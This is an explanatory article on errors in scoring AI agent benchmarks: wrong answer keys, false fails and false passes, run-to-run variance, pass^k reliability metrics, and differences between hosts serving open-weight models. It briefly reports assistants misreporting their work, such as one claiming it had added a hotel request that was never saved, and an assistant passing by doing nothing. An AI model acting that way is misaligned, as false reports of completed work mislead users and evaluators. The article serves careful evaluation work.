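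The experts may have made mistakes too. Their review took 89 hours, or an average of 10.8 minutes per run. If all three read every run, each spent less than four minutes on a typical one, which isn't long for a conversation with many tool calls. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed before settling their differences, so it isn't clear how many of the 92 runs were hard to judge.

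The researchers looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL runs. The scorer marked 25 of them as failures, five because the model gave an empty response and 20 because the final state didn't match the expected one. Some of the 20 were real failures in which the model had skipped a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in fields unrelated to the request, or the scorer stopped the run before the model could correct a mistake.

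### A wrong answer key and a doubtful pass

In one false fail from τ²-bench, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the assistant correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected calls and left the database in the expected state. The scorer failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that includes reservations the customer was cancelling.

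Vaghasiya and colleagues list this case under the shop tasks, although the shop doesn't sell flights. Either the example comes from a different set of tasks or the label on the 112 runs is wrong, so 9.8% may not be the rate for the shop tasks alone.

Wrong answer keys are a known problem in this family of tests. According to Princeton's page on the original airline test, the cleaned version avoids faults such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions.

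In the audit's main example of a false pass, a customer asked to return two orders. The assistant transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The database stayed the same, and the assistant passed.

This example is less clear than the first. The scorer would pass an unchanged database only if the test's author expected no change, so the author apparently thought the returns shouldn't go through. If the shop's policy ruled them out, the transfer may have been reasonable. If the policy allowed them, the answer key was wrong, and the assistant got credit for doing nothing.

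### What wrong verdicts do to a comparison

Of the 11 wrong verdicts on τ²-bench, eight were false fails and three were false passes. The official score was therefore five runs, or about 4.5 percentage points, too low. Vaghasiya and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the other three tests, so the official scores on those tests could be too high or too low.

Wrong verdicts also make models look more alike. Suppose that a model really succeeds on a share *p* of the tasks, and that the scorer rejects a share *f* of good runs and accepts a share *g* of bad ones. The official score is then

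*p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g*

Suppose a scorer marks 10% of successes as failures (*f*) and 20% of failures as successes (*g*). A model that succeeds on 60% of the tasks then scores 62%, and one that succeeds on 80% scores 76%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. Even a perfect model would score only 90%, and its developer might waste weeks looking for the cause of the other 10%.

This calculation assumes that the scorer is wrong equally often for every model, but one model may be more likely than another to use a wording or route that the scorer rejects.

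### State checks first, then a judge

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own test, Tool-Veritas, as a remedy. Programs inspect the state of a simulated environment after every turn, and a judge assesses only what the programs can't check. A run fails if it misses any required check.

If an assistant's call returns an error, the assistant gets a limited chance to correct it. The scorer records success on the first attempt separately from success after a correction, so a developer can see how often the assistant needed to correct its call.

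The researchers ran 70 tasks with six models and compared the 420 verdicts with those of experts. They agreed on 401, or 95.5%. All 19 disagreements were false fails:

| Model | Passes by Tool-Veritas (of 70) | Passes by the experts (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 41 |

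The tasks were mostly easy, and the experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a scorer that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. The reported agreement of 95.5% is only 8.6 percentage points higher. The remaining errors were spread unevenly across the models. By the experts' count, MiniMax-M3 ties with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-4o-mini ties with two newer models that Tool-Veritas ranks above it.

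The results provide little information about the judge, because the programs alone determined almost every verdict. The judge rejected only two of the 348 runs that the programs passed.

It also isn't clear how much better Tool-Veritas is than the four audited tests. Vaghasiya and colleagues tested Tool-Veritas, their own alternative, on different tasks and mostly with different models. The audit used one model per test (Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three), and another model's runs might have led to more or fewer scoring errors. A fairer comparison would score the same runs with both methods. The researchers acknowledge that their results support the design but don't rank the tests.

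### The same test 23 times

Even a scorer that is right on average can give a different score on the next run. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, the worst passed 55 of the 95 tasks (57.9%) and the best passed 73 (76.8%). The runs averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5.4 points.

Some of this variation comes from the model, which may choose different tools or wording each time. The rest comes from the scorer, whose key points and verdicts can also change from run to run. A tester could separate the two by scoring the same saved runs several times, but the audit didn't include this.

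Chance alone would produce most of the variation. If every task has the same chance *p* of passing, and the *n* tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the score is

*√(p(1 − p) / n)*

With *p* at 0.694 and *n* at 95, the standard deviation of the score is 4.7 points. It can't be higher for independent tasks with this average, and it will usually be lower because some tasks are much easier than others. For example, if the model always passes 46 tasks, always fails nine and has an even chance on the other 40, the average is still about 69%, but the standard deviation is 3.3 points.

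The measured standard deviation of 5.4 points is above the maximum of 4.7, so something may have affected many tasks in the same run, such as an outage at a search service. The evidence isn't strong, because 23 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a plausible range of about 4.2 to 7.6 points.

The 18.9-point gap between the best and worst runs is also close to what would be expected from 23 runs. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, and with a standard deviation of 4.7 it would typically be about 18 points.

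Scores still vary, but less, when a test has more tasks and no model judge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 500 coding tasks ten times in each of twelve set-ups and scored the results with ordinary software tests. Within each set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token, didn't remove the variation. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is ranked most likely, and these differences depend partly on which other requests the server is handling. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and could then produce entirely different solutions.

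Rerunning failed tasks can also raise a score by accident. Harness Lab, the software Vaghasiya and colleagues used for the audit, can repeat failed cases and merge the new results with the old ones. This is fair when a dropped connection caused the failure. But if a model has a 70% chance of passing each task and the tester repeats each failure once, the merged score will be about 91%.

### The margin of error of a single run

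A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 standard deviations either way. These are the margins for a model that passes 70% of its tasks in a single run, and for the difference between two such models:

| Number of tasks | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 points | ±18.0 points |
| 95 | ±9.2 points | ±13.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | ±5.7 points |
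| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points | ±1.8 points |

The margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is larger than for either score alone, because both scores are uncertain. On a test with 95 tasks, a three-point lead is almost no evidence that one model is better, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about two-thirds of the time. Each model would have to attempt about 1,800 tasks for a three-point lead to exceed the margin.

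These margins combine two kinds of uncertainty, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since the other model might have scored higher on a different but equally suitable set. Repeating the test with the same questions reduces only prediction noise.

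Comparing two models task by task on the same tasks can reduce the data noise considerably. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 tasks. Both pass 337, both fail 122, only A passes 28, and only B passes 13, so A leads by three points, 73% to 70%.

The models got the same result on 459 of the 500 tasks, so only the other 41 help show which is better. The margin based on those 41 is roughly 1.96 × √41 / 500, or ±2.5 points, so A is probably better. Comparing only the two totals gives a wider margin of about ±5.6 points, and with that margin the lead could easily be chance. Comparing task by task narrows the margin less if the models pass and fail very different tasks. Readers can make this comparison only if the published results include each task, not just total scores.

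### Succeeding every time

An average also can't show whether a model is consistent. A model that moves the call with Dana correctly three times out of four might pass a test, but few people would let it manage their calendar.

With *τ-bench*, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on the same task in all of *k* independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. It is stricter than an older measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but not an assistant that sends messages, because a correct second attempt doesn't undo a message to the wrong person.

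If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

*C(c, k) / C(n, k)*

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For a model with six successes in eight runs:

| Attempts (*k*) | Calculation | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| 2 | 15 / 28 | 54% |
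| 4 | 15 / 70 | 21% |
| 8 | 0 / 1 | 0% |

The simpler method of raising 75% to the fourth power gives 32%. This method overestimates on average because it can, in effect, count the same successful run more than once. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the formula above has no such bias.

The paper also warns against calculating pass^k from a model's overall average. Suppose that one model always passes the first of two tasks and never passes the second, while another has a 50% chance of passing each. Both average 50%, but pass^4 is 50% for the first model and about 6% for the second.

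*Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, shows how a model's results can vary between attempts at the same task. Each model attempted 25 tasks eight times each. In one setting, a Gemini model passed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model passed only 17 at least once, but it passed six all eight times.

According to the paper, pass^k predicts future success only if the attempts are independent and the set-up doesn't change. An outage that affects several attempts at once would mean they aren't independent, and a model update would change the set-up.

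### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

The largest of these repeated tests is ThinkingBox, from August 2026. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, or 10,140 runs per model. The tasks are requests to a shop, a travel company, a car insurer and two companies' internal support desks. The scorer compares the final database with the expected one, and a model judge also checks the reply in 30 of the tasks.

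Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a guest asks for a hotel room away from the lifts. The assistant says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

Less obvious failures are common too. Li, Ko and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the assistant made at least one call that changes records and ended the conversation normally. A scorer that checked only for those two signs would have passed all of these runs.

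These are the current results for seven of the models, in percent of tasks:

| Model | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 79.1 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 91.1 | 25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 86.8 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2 | 88.6 | 20.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 71.0 | 45.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4 | 93.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 89.3 | 7.5 |

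GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Kimi K3's results vary much more between attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, while Kimi K3 passed only 68 every time and failed just 31 every time. At least 116 of the tasks that GPT-6 Astra always failed can be passed, because Kimi K3 passed them at least once. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also finds a large gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it covers.

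The last column of the table is the share of tasks that a model passed in all 20 runs. The paper's own pass^20 column is less suitable for comparisons. It uses the simpler method, which counts a task with 19 successes in 20 runs as 0.36 of a pass. Li, Ko and colleagues chose this method because the unbiased formula gives zero to every task with even one failure. The simpler method raises GPT-5.4's score from 25.2% to 30.6%. But the figure for Claude Opus 5 equals its share of tasks passed in all 20 runs, so the column seems to mix the two methods.

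Li, Ko and colleagues also count technical errors as failures, which lowers a score that requires passing all 20 attempts much more than a score based on one. If 1% of runs failed at random for technical reasons, a perfect model would still average 99% but would pass all 20 attempts on only about 82% of tasks. Random false fails by a model judge would have the same effect.

Twenty runs make the averages only slightly more precise than a single run would, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about ±3.7 points, compared with about ±4.1 for a single run, so its 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 could be chance. If a tester only wants an average, money is better spent on new tasks than on repeated runs, but pass^k requires repeated runs.

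Claude Opus 4.6 averages 37.9% in Microsoft's August account but 32.1% in the current version of the paper. With more than 10,000 runs on the same tasks, random variation should change the average by less than a point or so between reruns, so something in the test, the settings or the hosted model must have changed.

### The same model on different hosts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so that other companies can run it, and users can often choose between many of these hosts. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 hosts that offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in late 2025. Their listed prices tended to be close to the developer's, but they differed more in speed, the length of text they accepted, the features they supported and how they reported errors. A host with a low length limit could cut off a long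 chain of tool calls that another host would complete.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tests how well other hosts run them. In its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and to its own service, then compares the responses in two ways.

The first measure, trigger similarity, is an F1 score for whether the model makes a tool call. It treats the decisions of Moonshot's own service as correct. The score is *2b / (h + m)*, where *h* is the number of requests on which the host makes a call, *m* is the number on which Moonshot's service does, and *b* is the number on which both do. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool-call responses whose calls fit the schema.

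These are some of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025. The hosts may well have fixed their problems since then.

| Host | Responses with a tool call | Trigger similarity | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 73% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,893 | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 68.1% | 83.0% |

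Moonshot set the threshold at 73% because its own service scored only about 76% when the company compared two of its runs. If both runs made about the same number of calls, they differed on whether to call a tool for nearly a quarter of the requests. The threshold therefore can't detect small differences between hosts. A host that called a tool on every request would still score about 66%.

Results from another host, Groq, show why the test needs both measures. Groq's deployment of an earlier version of Kimi K2 had perfect schema accuracy but a trigger similarity of 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot considers acceptable for that version. Neither measure shows whether a call was right for the user.

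vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces one such difference to its causes. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models. On the 4,000 requests, the earlier version of Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service but only 218 on vLLM. The model was the same, but the software around it had three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
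- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM changed its format, which put a stray piece of code into the prompt.
- The program that extracts tool calls discarded valid ones if their identifiers lacked an expected prefix.

After the developers fixed the prompt, the model made 1,007 valid calls, and trigger similarity reached 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's service is compared with itself. Another 318 responses still contained invalid calls, some of them to tools that the request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting what the model can write, which vLLM didn't yet do. A test on the original vLLM set-up would have made the model look bad at calling tools.

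Moonshot has since included this test in a broader set of checks. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company reports that many of the odd scores people sent in came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, but that differences between hosts were widespread even without those errors.

Developers can run similar checks. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* repeats the comparison with 2,000 of Moonshot's requests. EvalScope's *A Guide to Agent Tool Calling Evaluation* describes a version for any model, in which each request is labeled as needing a tool call or not. Kimi K2 Thinking labeled the ready-made requests, so another model can lose points for a correct decision if Kimi's label is wrong. Developers can avoid this by writing their own requests and labels.

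Anyone publishing a score for an open-weight model should name the host and the date as well as the model. Some developers reach hosts through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which can send requests for one model to different hosts. Moonshot's instructions for testing through OpenRouter specify a single host for the whole test.
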